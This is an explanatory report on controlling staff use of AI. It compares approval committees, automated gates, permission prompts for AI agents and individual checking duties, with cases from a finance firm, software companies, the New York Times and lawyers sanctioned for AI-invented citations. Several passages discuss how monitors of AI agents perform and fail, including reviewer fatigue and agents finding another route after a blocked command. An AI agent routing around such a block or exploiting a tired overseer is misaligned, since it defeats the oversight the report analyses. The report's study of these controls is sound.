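# Approval gates and individual duties in organizational AI use

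## Approval gates and individual duties: what they are and how to compare them

Organizations control how their staff use artificial intelligence (AI) in two main ways. They can require someone else to approve a use of AI before it goes ahead, or they can let staff proceed and hold them responsible for checking the output. Many rules combine the two.

Suppose an analyst at an investment firm wants an AI model to summarize forty client files before a meeting. Under an approval gate, the analyst submits a form that names the tool, the files and the purpose, and can't put any files into the tool until a committee approves. The committee, which might include a lawyer and a security engineer, may refuse because the tool's vendor keeps copies of whatever customers upload, or it may approve on condition that the analyst first removes the account numbers.

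Under a diligence duty, the analyst uploads the files the same morning. The firm's policy makes the analyst responsible for choosing a suitable tool, removing what the vendor should not see, and checking each summary against its source file. If a summary misstates a client's holdings and the client loses money, the analyst answers to a manager for it.

An approval gate is a point where a use of AI stops until someone or something other than the user approves it. A diligence duty lets the user go ahead but makes that person responsible for checking the AI's output or actions. Suppose a firm's committee must approve an analyst's use of AI to summarize client data. The committee can prevent a leak of that data, but it cannot catch a wrong figure in a summary that has not been written yet. To catch that, the firm would need a second gate before the summary goes to the client. A diligence duty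 covers both mistakes, provided the analyst does the checking.

### Two questions that sort the controls

Most controls on AI use can be classified by whether the action waits for a decision and who makes that decision. Both questions are familiar to auditors. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, sets the rules by which those agencies guard against error and fraud. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) distinguishes, mainly by timing, between preventive controls, which aim to avoid an unintended event, and detective controls, which aim to discover and correct it afterwards. Under the same standards, managers should divide authorizing, processing, recording and reviewing among different people, so that no one person controls every key part of a transaction. The standards also allow automated controls, which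 GAO considers generally more reliable because they are less prone to human error.

| Control | Does the action wait? | Who decides? | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval committee | Yes | People other than the user | Approval gate |
| Automated gate | Yes | Software, often another AI model | Approval gate |
| Permission prompt | Yes | The user | Gate in form, duty in substance |
| Liability after the fact | No | The user; a manager, court or regulator judges later | Diligence duty |

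Permission prompts are hard to classify as either approval gates or individual duties. AI agents are systems that carry out a task in several steps by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Before a risky step, the agent prompts its user for approval. The prompt resembles a gate because the action waits for a decision, but the user who decides also set the task and wants it finished, and nobody else reviews the action. If the user approves without reading the request, the action goes ahead unchecked. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that such requests blur the line between user and overseer, and that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users.

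Requiring a person to click "approve" may add little protection. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose a scale of agent autonomy in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. At the fourth level, the user is an "approver" who deals with the agent only when it meets an obstacle or needs a signature on something consequential. At the fifth, the user only watches. In a safety test of whether an agent can earn money by itself, a fifth-level agent would pass and a fourth-level agent would fail because it needs a signature. But Feng and colleagues point out that the two carry similar risks if the fourth-level agent needs only a simple approval.

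Records can show whether the person answering an approval prompt is actually making a decision. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) suggest that banks classify an agent by how its approvals work in practice, whatever the software's settings require. A system counts as one in which a person approves every material action only if the log shows reviewers taking time, sometimes editing proposals and sometimes rejecting them. If the log shows reflexive acceptance, Hsu and colleagues move the system up to the next tier of autonomy, in which the agent handles the whole task and turns to a person only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. They also suggest occasionally inserting harmless but incorrect proposals and counting how many the reviewers stop. Committees should be tested the same way. A committee that approves every form within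 a minute has some value because it is separate from the user, but it is hardly making decisions.

A diligence duty gets its force from the consequences of breaching it. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, asked when society should control accidents through rules set in advance and when through lawsuits. His answer depended on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the person at fault could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. These factors carry over fairly well to the analyst. The analyst knows the files better than any committee does, though the committee may know the vendor better. No analyst could pay for a leak of forty clients' records. The analyst also faces no consequences for a wrong figure that nobody traces back to them.

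Shavell's companion model, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), found that either regulation or liability could outperform the other. Regulation is weaker when the regulator lacks information, and liability is weaker when those who cause harm might escape suit or be unable to pay. Using both was generally better than relying on one. GAO favors prevention more strongly. It tells managers to consider preventive controls first, because they are generally the most cost-efficient and are effective against fraud and improper payments. Where prevention would be better but is not feasible, it tells them to strengthen and speed up detection. Whether prevention should also come first for AI depends on how the controls perform.

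### The terms of the comparison

Of the uses or actions a control checks, its catch rate is the share of harmful ones it stops, and its false-block rate is the share of harmless ones it stops by mistake. Engineers usually report misses instead of catches. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, in which the AI company Anthropic describes an automated gate for its coding agent, reports a false-negative rate, the share of dangerous actions that get through, which is one minus the catch rate. It also reports the false-block rate, which it calls the false-positive rate. There is a tradeoff between catching harmful actions and avoiding false blocks, because a checker that blocks more readily stops more of both harmful and harmless actions. Catch rates can differ widely between controls, from 13.6% for people answering permission prompts to 89% for an automated gate in a test reported in Anthropic's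 *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Both rates depend on agreement about what is harmful. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had an AI model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, and label the same 125 actions of coding agents, most of them hard cases. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one labeled 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones did. Still, a catch rate is hard to interpret without knowing who labeled the harmful cases.

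Coverage is the share of all AI use that passes through the control. A committee can review requests well and still see only a small part of what staff do. Much of the rest may be shadow AI, which a scholarly definition quoted in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes as "the unsanctioned use of AI systems outside approved governance frameworks". Waivers also reduce coverage. A waiver is official permission to skip a control in a particular case, as when the committee's chair lets the analyst go ahead today because the meeting is tomorrow.

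Loosening is any change that removes a control, narrows it or lets more use bypass it. Waivers are one form of loosening. Replacing a control with an equally protective one is not loosening, so a firm can swap its committee for an automated gate without loosening anything if the software stops as much harm as the committee did.

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person is asked to approve many mostly harmless requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how users grow used to confirmation prompts and begin to approve without scrutiny, so the control no longer works as a check. Fatigue lowers the catch rate but not coverage, so a firm that counts only how many actions were reviewed will not notice it.

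Internal deployment, finally, is the use of an AI model inside the company that built it, often before release and with fewer safeguards. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) expects companies to use the most advanced systems internally first. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), internal use differs in that the models run in different configurations, with privileged access and on high-stakes work. The public is also not there to notice when something goes wrong. This matters for who decides, because the user, the approver and anyone who later judges the result may all work for the same employer.

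### How much harm gets through

These quantities fit into one short formula. Let N be the number of uses in some period and p the share of them that are harmful, so that N × p uses are harmful. The control sees a fraction of these equal to its coverage, and stops a fraction of what it sees equal to its catch rate. What remains is the harm that gets through:

**N × p × (1 − coverage × catch rate)**

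Coverage and catch rate affect the result only through their product. A gate that reviews half of all use and stops 90% of the harm in it does exactly as well as one that reviews 90% of use and stops half the harm in it.

In a hypothetical firm, staff use AI 10,000 times in a year, and 20 of those uses are harmful. If a diligence duty applies to every use and staff who check their own work catch 30% of the harmful ones, the duty stops 20 × 1 × 0.30 = 6. If the firm instead has a gate with a 90% catch rate and half of all use passes through it, the gate stops 20 × 0.50 × 0.90 = 9. If only 30% passes through, the gate stops 5.4 on average, fewer than the duty, even though its catch rate is three times as high. The gate stops more than the duty only when 0.90 × coverage (the share of use that passes through the gate) is greater than 0.30, so coverage must exceed one third.

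The break-even point depends on how well the duty works. If staff caught only 10% of harmful uses, the gate would match the duty by covering a ninth of all use. The firm can also combine the two. If it gates half of all use and the duty still catches 30% of harmful uses in the other half, the gate stops 9 harmful uses and the duty stops 3 of the 10 in the ungated half, for a total of 12. This agrees with Shavell's finding about joint use, but the 30% rate is optimistic for staff who are avoiding the gate, since people who hide a use from the committee may also check it less carefully.

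The formula assumes that harmful uses are equally common inside and outside the control. Disease screening has the same structure, and researchers have done some testing of the assumption there. *Indicators to identify cancer screening providers with suboptimal case detection* distinguishes "test sensitivity", which corresponds to the catch rate, from "programme sensitivity", which also counts the cases missed because people never came. *Cost-effectiveness of Screening Program for Chronic Q Fever, the Netherlands* simply assumes that the disease is as common among people who stay away as among those who attend. But *Prevalence and under-detection of gambiense human African trypanosomiasis during mass screening sessions*, a study of sleeping sickness in Uganda and Sudan, found otherwise. In one area, observed prevalence where turnout was lowest was about 2.8 times that where nearly everyone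 came, as one would expect if infected people were more likely to attend.

In an office the bias could go in either direction. Conscientious staff may send the committee their doubtful cases and skip it for routine ones, which makes the gate more effective than the formula predicts. The gate does worse if staff who expect a refusal quietly take the client files to a personal account. Replacing coverage in the formula with the share of *harmful* uses that pass through the gate corrects for this bias. If the gate in the example covers half of all use but only 30% of the harmful uses, it stops 5.4 harmful uses, fewer than the duty does, even though its coverage is well above one third.

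The formula also treats the catch rate as fixed while coverage grows, which is doubtful with human reviewers. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. When every request went to this reviewer, 57% of dangerous actions got through. At the best setting, which sent 64% of requests, 42% got through. Turan assumed the fatigue curve behind this result and did not measure it, so the simulation shows what could happen with a tired reviewer but is little evidence of how often it does. In the example, if the gate's catch rate fell from 90% to 40% as coverage rose from half to all uses, the gate would stop 8 harmful uses instead of 9.

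### Delay and false blocks

Approval gates also block and delay harmless uses. At 50% coverage, 5,000 uses need approval, and 4,990 of them are harmless. With a false-block rate of 2%, the gate blocks about 100 harmless uses while stopping 9 harmful ones. If the committee takes two days over each request, it delays all 5,000 uses by two days.

The harm from a false block depends on the gate. If a committee wrongly refuses the analyst, the analyst may lose the whole project, whereas an agent whose command is wrongly blocked by an automated gate receives the reason and, by Anthropic's account, usually finds another way with a single retry. Delay and false blocks can also reduce coverage, because they give staff a reason to go around the gate and managers a reason to loosen it. In the example, the gate no longer does better than the duty once a third of the 5,000 gated uses move elsewhere.

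The duty also takes staff time, which is less visible because it is spread over everyone's day. Six minutes of checking on each of 10,000 uses comes to 1,000 hours a year, and if staff skip the check to save time, the catch rate falls even though no rule has changed. Compared with the duty, the gate at 50% coverage stops three more harmful uses and saves the 1,000 hours of checking, but it causes 5,000 waits and about 100 wrong refusals. Whether the gate is the better choice depends on what a harmful use does. A firm could sensibly gate uses that might leak forty clients' records, since nobody can recall them, and leave summaries of public filings to the analyst, who can correct a clumsy one in a minute.

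## Approval committees and tool bans in companies

FinCo, a pseudonym for a global financial services firm, required committee approval for AI proposals at every level of risk, rather than only for the riskiest. A year later, its staff were using unapproved AI tools more widely than before. *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI* (van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet, 2026), a briefing from an MIT research center, describes the case based on interviews with 17 of the firm's leaders in 2025.

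### FinCo's committees and its internal chatbot

When generative AI became popular in late 2022, FinCo's staff began using public tools on their own to draft client messages, summarize reports and write marketing copy. This alarmed executives, since a data breach or a regulatory violation can threaten a financial firm's existence. Several departments drew up principles, including a ban on automated decision-making. The board then asked for a comprehensive AI policy, which took close to a year and involved hundreds of people.

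FinCo also set up AI Review Committees, with members from several departments. Each proposal received a risk rating. Regional committees reviewed low- and medium-risk proposals monthly, and a corporate committee reviewed high-risk proposals quarterly. For experiments, the firm built FinGPT, an internal wrapper that sat between staff and the approved language models. FinGPT blocked outbound internet traffic, logged conversations and masked information that could identify a person. Staff still needed approval from both the legal team and the relevant committee before they could use it.

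A year later, according to van der Meulen and colleagues, innovation had "ground to a halt". The policy was out of date by the time it was finished. One low-risk AI agent prototype, which involved no sensitive data, took six months to get approved. Committee members who worried about risk consistently outnumbered those who argued for new projects. Outside the committees, the risk, compliance, legal, procurement and architecture teams each applied their own criteria, and nobody coordinated them. Frustrated teams went back to unapproved tools, and vendors began pitching directly to business leaders who were making no progress through official channels.

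Van der Meulen and colleagues attribute the six-month wait to the volume of proposals, which was too high for the fixed monthly schedule. The schedule alone can't explain a wait that long, because if a committee clears its whole list every month, a proposal waits about two weeks on average and a month at most. A low-risk rating did not shorten the wait. Suppose a regional committee can decide 20 proposals a month and receives 25. The backlog grows by five a month, so after a year 60 proposals are waiting and a new one takes three months to reach the front. The committee could stop the backlog growing by letting five low-risk proposals a month go ahead without review.

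The sign-offs for FinGPT are harder to defend than the queue, because they delayed access to FinCo's own automated masking and so reduced its coverage. An employee who gave up waiting and pasted a client report into a public chatbot lost the masking and left no log. Suppose the masking would stop 80% of leaks if everyone used FinGPT. If the wait drives half of the risky use to public chatbots, the masking stops only 40%, and the sign-offs would have to prevent another 40% to make up the difference.

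The board eventually urgently ordered a redesign of the whole arrangement. Van der Meulen and colleagues do not report what FinCo changed, so the case is evidence of how committees can fail but not of how to fix them.

### Minimum viable governance

As a remedy, van der Meulen and colleagues propose "minimum viable governance", the least control that still manages risk effectively and leaves an organization free to pursue opportunities. It lies between two limits. Above the upper limit, controls hold back innovation more than they reduce risk, and the warning signs are a rise in shadow AI and longer waits for decisions. More incidents or gaps in the audit trail are signs that an organization has fallen below the lower limit and is running unacceptable risks. Within those limits, managers should be able to adjust or retire a control quickly, build oversight into the tools themselves, make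 departments' reviews work as one system, and weigh the harm from delay alongside the risk.

Their examples of this come from other organizations. One highly regulated organization sorts its AI projects into three tiers. High-risk projects go to a full committee, mid-tier projects can proceed on self-service platforms with controls already set up, and teams with low-risk projects go ahead on their own with approved tools. Staff fill in a simple form, which reviewers can read without waiting for a meeting. The organization also periodically reassesses its projects' risk, since a small experiment may become something that thousands of customers depend on.

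In effect, the lowest tier gives staff a duty of diligence and restricts which tools they may use. Whether moving projects from a committee to this tier loosens control depends on how much harm the approved tools prevent. A healthcare organization in the same research placed its language models behind software that logs every interaction, checks outputs for invented facts and filters out policy violations. Van der Meulen and colleagues do not report what share of problems this software or any committee catches.

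This gap matters most for FinCo. The briefing gives no count of the proposals that the committees refused or improved, or of leaks and other incidents before and after the committees began work. A six-month delay to a prototype might be justified if the committees stopped one project that would have exposed thousands of clients' records, but it was a waste if they stopped nothing of the kind. A leader at another large financial firm told the researchers that "the biggest risk is that we move too slowly", but judging that claim requires knowing what the slower process prevents.

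It is also unclear how much FinCo's committees contributed to the growth in shadow AI. Generative AI was spreading through offices in those years, so unapproved use might have grown at FinCo even without committees. Van der Meulen and colleagues have no comparison firm, and they spoke to leaders, who may know of unapproved use only secondhand. The firm's pseudonym makes the account more candid but prevents outsiders from checking it. Still, the leaders say that workarounds followed delays, as one would expect when a public chatbot is free and a committee takes months. One firm is enough to show that an approval gate can lead employees to use AI without approval, but not how often this happens.

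Van der Meulen and colleagues also cite earlier research from their center on "minimum viable policy", in which a few principles replace detailed rules. Organizations that were good at this halved the average time they took to make complex decisions, and their teams identified new opportunities at three times the rate of others. Neither figure measures harm. Well-run firms may also be better at both writing short policies and making decisions, without one causing the other. The center is funded by member organizations, including JPMorgan Chase, Barclays and the consultancy PwC, and some of them presumably want to speed up their own committees.

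### Rules for software engineers

Few companies have committees as elaborate as FinCo's. For *LLM Company Policies and Policy Implications in Software Organizations* (2025), Khojah, Mohamad and colleagues interviewed 11 managers at 11 organizations about their rules for chatbots. Most of the managers worked in Sweden and the others in Switzerland, India and the Netherlands, for employers ranging from tiny startups to large aviation and car companies. In most of these organizations, staff learned the rules by word of mouth, by email or in a company-wide announcement, and the rules were often a single line, such as not to share confidential information.

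The strictest controls did not depend on anyone's diligence. An Indian IT services company, which the researchers call ITServeCo, allowed only the chatbots it provided and blocked all others with a firewall. AeroCo, an aviation company, built its own chatbot with a separate environment for each level of security clearance, so that developers could not upload any documents. AeroCo and the other two firms in aviation and car-making kept chatbots out of software development.

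Training was the most common way to get staff to follow the rules, and managers generally thought it worked better than pointing people to a document. ITServeCo repeated its training every six months and adapted it to each role, so that software testers practiced on the kind of material they handle. Other companies relied on light encouragement, inviting staff to experiment and paying for special subscriptions for those who needed an outside chatbot. AeroCo and AutoCo, a car company, offered staff a safer chatbot but hardly promoted it, largely because of the cost. The saving may not be worthwhile if staff who have never heard of the safer chatbot use a public one instead.

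Khojah and colleagues describe a tradeoff between these approaches. A firewall is easier to enforce but may hinder innovation or push people into workarounds, while encouragement gives staff more freedom but depends on their cooperation. The managers' experience makes this credible. However, the study did not measure leaks, workarounds or code quality, so it can't rank the approaches and is better evidence of which controls companies choose than of how well they work.

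None of the 11 companies had a policy on what happens to an employee who breaks the rules. Interviewees explained that no such case had come up yet. Some companies, particularly those that barred chatbots from development, wanted to keep records of staff prompts but did not check them against the policy, so violations could have gone unnoticed. Without checks or defined consequences, these companies had little means of enforcing their rules. The manager of one small education company, EduCo, preferred to treat mistakes as lessons for everyone, including whoever had written the training. That may encourage staff to admit errors, but it works only for errors that somebody notices.

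The duty to check output was better supported because it relied on existing procedures. Most of the companies expected engineers to verify anything a chatbot wrote, including through code review, using the same tests and inspections they applied to work by people. Even so, EduCo's chief executive had noticed that some junior staff took the chatbot's answers "too much for granted", and some companies kept juniors away from chatbots until they had shown that they could use them responsibly.

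### What workers with a policy know

A duty to protect data also requires staff to understand where the data goes. *Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT at work. In the survey, 103 said their employer had a policy on generative AI, and 121 said it had none or that they knew of none. Participants answered 11 true-or-false questions about how ChatGPT stores and processes data.

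Participants got 36% right on average. That is worse than guessing, but they could also answer "unsure", which counted as wrong. Workers with a policy did better but still averaged below 40%. The correlation between having a policy and knowing more was 0.15, so having a policy accounts for only about 2% of the variation in scores (0.15 squared).

Among the 103 workers with a policy, the most common rule, which 47 of them reported, was to remove identifying details before entering data into ChatGPT. Yet 90% of all participants wrongly believed that the company behind ChatGPT guaranteed to anonymize personal information, which gave them less reason to remove those details themselves. Only about 22 participants avoided this mistake, so at least about 80 of the workers with a policy made it.

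Workers who had a policy used ChatGPT for a wider range of tasks, so policies did not appear to discourage use. Nirschl and colleagues infer that clear rules help people explore safely. Among workers without a policy, those who worried more about privacy used ChatGPT less often and for fewer tasks. The survey found no such link among workers who had a policy. Nirschl and colleagues suggest that rules reduce the need to rely on personal judgment. Another possibility is that a policy reassures people who still don't know where their data goes, making them less cautious without teaching them much about the risks.

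The survey doesn't show which reading is right. Its separate models for the two groups are weak evidence that the groups differ, because a link can be statistically significant in one modest sample and not in another by chance. Employers who care about privacy may also be more likely both to write policies and to hire better-informed people. The answers date from around early 2024, when ChatGPT's business plans were new, and the survey did not record which version participants used or examine what they typed. It included only ChatGPT users, so it left out anyone whom a policy had stopped from using ChatGPT altogether.

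### Bans and shadow AI

Some employers have tried to prevent careless use by banning the tool. Samsung and JPMorgan blocked ChatGPT in 2023. Hospitals in Australia banned it after staff entered patients' data without consent to produce clinical reports. Nirschl and colleagues argue that a block is ineffective because employees will turn to other public tools, some less carefully vetted. This is a prediction, and they offer no evidence of what staff at Samsung or JPMorgan did after the block. *Bring Your Own AI*, an earlier MIT Sloan Management Review article from the same MIT center that studied FinCo, also concluded that bans don't work. Its research drew on more than 70 data and technology executives at 50 organizations between late 2023 and August 2024. Executives can say whether their bans were hard to enforce, but they are unlikely to know how many employees quietly ignored them.

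A ban can be worth having even if it doesn't stop everyone. If it halves the number of people who paste patient records into a public chatbot, it halves the risk of a leak by that route, provided the rest don't become more careless. The case against bans depends on what the remaining users do, which employers have trouble observing. A firewall log covers the office network but not employees' own phones, and a survey relies on people admitting that they broke a rule.

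The size of shadow AI also depends on what counts as unapproved. In the survey by Nirschl and colleagues, 54% of people who used ChatGPT at work had no employer policy or knew of none. Counting all use without explicit permission as shadow AI would include most of this group, while counting only use that breaks a rule would include none of them, because they knew of no rule. The narrower count would depend on how many of the other 46% ignored their policies, which the survey did not measure. Van der Meulen and colleagues also give no percentage for shadow AI at FinCo, before or after the committees.

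This ambiguous middle ground is probably large. Giray, Demirörs and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering*, surveyed 204 software practitioners in 38 countries between May and November 2025 and found that 80% used generative AI regularly. Many of their organizations provided access to tools, but fewer invested in training or clear policies. A company in that position could cut its shadow AI considerably just by approving tools its staff already use, even if nobody changed how they used them. A fall in reported shadow AI is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the company also knows what data is going into the tools.

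### The New York Times and Photoshop 2027

Training and penalties help only if users can see what they are supposed to check. In November 2026, The New York Times told its freelance photographers to avoid Adobe's Photoshop 2027 on its assignments, at least temporarily. The Verge reported the restriction on November 24, and a Times spokesperson confirmed it, according to Editor and Publisher's *New York Times tells photographers to avoid latest Photoshop over AI concerns*.

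*Your AI Policy Ends Where the Auto Setting Begins* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the Times already had a clear rule against photographers using generative AI on news photographs. The photo department warned in its email that the new version uses AI in ways a photographer may not notice, and that this "can result in metadata identifying photographs as AI-generated". Metadata is information stored in an image file about how the picture was taken and edited. The email did not name any feature, and nobody has identified a Times photograph that the software altered or mislabeled.

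Photoshop's Remove tool, which erases unwanted objects from a picture, illustrates the difficulty, although the Times did not mention it. The tool can be set to use generative AI, to avoid it, or to choose automatically for each part of the picture. In the automatic setting, a photographer who erases a speck of dust may break the rule without deciding to use generative AI. More diligence would not help much, because the software makes that choice.

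Labeling an edited image raises a separate problem from editing it. Adobe's software automatically records the use of certain generative tools in the file, and users can't turn this off. Adobe attributes the practice to new transparency laws in California and the European Union. Other companies then decide what to show the public. Brinsa recounts that in 2024 Meta labeled images "Made with AI," including photographs with only minor retouching, and changed the wording after photographers complained. A reader who sees such a label on a news photograph could reasonably conclude that the event never happened.

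Banning a version let the Times replace a check that photographers might be unable to make with a check of the version number, which takes a few seconds. This is still a diligence duty, because the photographers do the checking, but they can now see what they are checking. Brinsa thinks this makes the ban the right decision.

The ban is still a crude control. It rules out even harmless edits in Photoshop 2027, and it doesn't solve the older problem, because the Remove tool has had its automatic setting since October 2024. Photoshop 2026, which the Times still allows, can also add AI labels, according to *Photoshop 2027 的 AI 標記與紐約時報給接案攝影師的限制* (2026), a Chinese-language digest of the news reports and Adobe's help pages. The digest also says that Adobe's installer removes the old version by default when installing the new one. A photographer who updates without thinking may therefore have to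 reinstall the permitted version before the next assignment.

The photo department could also check the files themselves. Brinsa tried one generative tool in Photoshop 2027 and found the AI record in every exported image in the three common web formats, even after turning off the optional credentials in the settings. Photoshop showed a warning only at export, after the edit was already in the file. Free software can read these records, so the department could scan each photograph on arrival and hold back any that carried one until an editor had spoken to the photographer. This automated gate would catch the unwanted labels whichever version the photographer used. It would miss a generative edit that left no record, as happened in Brinsa's test with BMP, an older image format that cannot store one.

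## Lawyers' duty to check what AI writes

In most US courts, a lawyer can write a brief with any AI tool without prior approval, but must check the result before filing it. A judge can fine a lawyer who doesn't, remove them from the case or refer them for professional discipline. By contrast, none of the 11 software organizations that Khojah and colleagues studied had decided what to do about an employee who broke the rules on chatbots. Courts also publish many of their decisions in these cases, so readers can learn more from lawyers' failures than from those of FinCo's staff.

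### Who answers for a filing

In federal civil cases, lawyers' duty to check what AI writes comes mainly from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, and states have similar rules. Anyone who files a brief certifies that existing law supports its legal arguments, or that there is a serious argument for changing the law. Before filing, lawyers must make "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", as the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware restated in 2026. The rule also binds people who represent themselves. According to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*, many judges respond to AI-written filings by reminding lawyers and self-represented litigants of the rule.

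The duty to check a text applies no matter who or what wrote it. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Vice Chancellor Lori Will of Delaware's Court of Chancery (2026) explained that lawyers cannot delegate the inquiry to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program. The court's version of Rule 11 also makes a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations, barring exceptional circumstances.

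Rules of professional conduct impose a second set of duties. The American Bar Association (ABA) writes model rules that states adapt and enforce. Its Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies them to generative AI. Lawyers must understand the tools they use, keep clients' information confidential, tell courts the truth and supervise the people who work for them. How much checking an output needs depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer might only skim a list of AI-suggested questions for a witness, but would have to look up every case an AI cites in a brief.

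An invented citation can breach both sets of rules even if the lawyer believed it was real, because looking up the case would have shown that it wasn't. Paying for a specialist research tool does not remove the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article that found invented or false material in 17% to 33% of answers from leading legal research tools. Newer tools may do better than the ones tested, which are now old.

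The first famous case was Mata v. Avianca, in a New York federal court in 2023. Two lawyers used ChatGPT to oppose an airline's motion to dismiss an injury claim and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He penalized them for refusing to correct the record as well as for the original mistake.

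### Counting the failures

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started a public database of these cases in April 2025. About a month later, it held 129 cases from 12 countries, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. By November 23, 2026, it held 2,334, according to Robert's (2026) *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. An October count by Vaquill, a legal software vendor, suggests that about two thirds come from the United States.

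Robert also gives the number of recorded cases for each quarter of 2026: 462, 435, 376 and, so far in the fourth, 117. These add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 for all earlier years combined. The quarterly number has been falling, which Charlotin attributes largely to better AI models and tools.

Some of the fall probably comes from delay in recording cases. On May 17, 2026, the database listed 1,455 cases. Current figures show 1,406 cases by the end of March, and an even pace would have added about 225 by May 17. The database should therefore have held about 1,630 and was missing roughly 175. Counts for the last quarter or two will probably rise in the same way as Charlotin finds older decisions. Still, a delay of that size is unlikely to explain all of the drop from 462 to 117, even though the fourth quarter had more than five weeks left to run.

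Charlotin includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, with a few exceptions at Charlotin's discretion. Each entry therefore depends on someone filing the false material, an opponent or judge noticing it, the judge writing about it, and Charlotin finding the decision. Charlotin relies on referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and coverage is best where court records are easy to get.

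A count of recorded cases doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI. Suppose lawyers file a million AI-assisted documents in a year and courts record 1,000 with invented material, an apparent failure rate of 0.1%. If courts record only one bad filing in twenty, the true rate is 2%. If lawyers also filed ten million such documents rather than one million, it is 0.2%. To calculate how often the diligence duty works, researchers would also need to know how many invented citations lawyers found and deleted before filing, which lawyers have no reason to report.

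Detection has also changed since 2023. Opposing lawyers now know what to look for and can buy software to help find it, including a checker that Charlotin developed from the database. More detection would raise the count even if lawyers had become more careful. But judges who have seen many such filings may handle minor ones with a quiet warning, which would lower the count. Charlotin tells Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". His view deserves some weight because he sells a checker and has a commercial interest in saying the opposite, but it also lacks a denominator.

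Researchers could measure invented citations better by checking references whether or not anyone had complained about them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) did this for 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers, and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 invented ones. Legal citations are also easy to verify, so researchers could audit a random sample of briefs in the same way. Estimating how many filings used AI is harder, but Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a Stanford analysis of 127,518 complaints from four county courts in California and Oklahoma, calibrated with known hallucination cases.

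### The range of penalties

People who represent themselves account for many of the database's entries, including three of the five from April to June 2023. The duty to check what AI writes has less force for them because they have no license or professional reputation to lose. Courts can still dismiss their cases. In June 2023, a court in Maine dismissed one such plaintiff's complaint and ordered the plaintiff to pay the other side's costs.

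Penalties for lawyers vary widely. At the low end, a federal magistrate judge in California fined a lawyer $250 in November 2025 over case citations made up by AI. But the judge also struck the lawyer's motion to approve a settlement over workers' pay, barred its refiling and referred the lawyer to a conduct committee, according to Maatman, Noelle and Underwood (2026), in *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement*. This delayed payment to the workers, who had done nothing wrong.

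Other courts have gone further. A judge in a Massachusetts insurance dispute barred a California lawyer from the case and ordered payment of up to $10,000 in costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. An Ontario lawyer had to pay the provincial regulator $31,150, the highest such figure in Canada according to an expert in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026). The European Court of Human Rights banned a lawyer in November 2026 whose submission was full of citation errors, according to So's *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use* (2026).

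Lawyers often make things worse by concealing AI errors. According to Mealey's *Attempts To Hide AI Use Show Bad Faith* (2026), a federal judge in California found bad faith when a lawyer failed three times to disclose that AI had caused the errors. The judge imposed a $2,500 penalty and required a declaration in every case in which the lawyer appears. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who blamed invented quotations on mistakenly filing a draft. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that the prosecutor had knowingly violated the duty of candor. Judges are right to treat a cover-up more harshly than a mistake, but heavy penalties for mistakes also give lawyers a reason to hide them.

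### Leiske v. Kidd, a failure at a firm with a policy

In January 2026, Richard Rollo, a lawyer at the Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger, filed a brief in a dispute over legal fees. The other side replied that the brief contained invented quotations and legal claims that the cited cases did not support. The next day Rollo admitted using generative AI to revise the text without verifying the citations, attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review, and filed a corrected version. It removed the quotation marks around the false statements but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

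Rollo then complained that the other side should have discussed the errors privately before telling the court. Will disagreed, because there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer gives a court false citations. In July, the judge ordered both Rollo and the firm to explain why they should not be sanctioned. Rollo had to give a timeline showing who entered the prompts and how the firm checked the citations. The firm had to produce its AI policies and say how it had communicated them.

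According to Brinsa's account of the answers, the firm had taken precautions against AI errors. Its policy from July 2025 required an experienced lawyer to check anything AI produced for errors and omissions, and over 200 of its staff had taken a course on AI ethics. Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool the firm had not approved for general use. Rollo gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without personally verifying the cases or rechecking the citations after their review.

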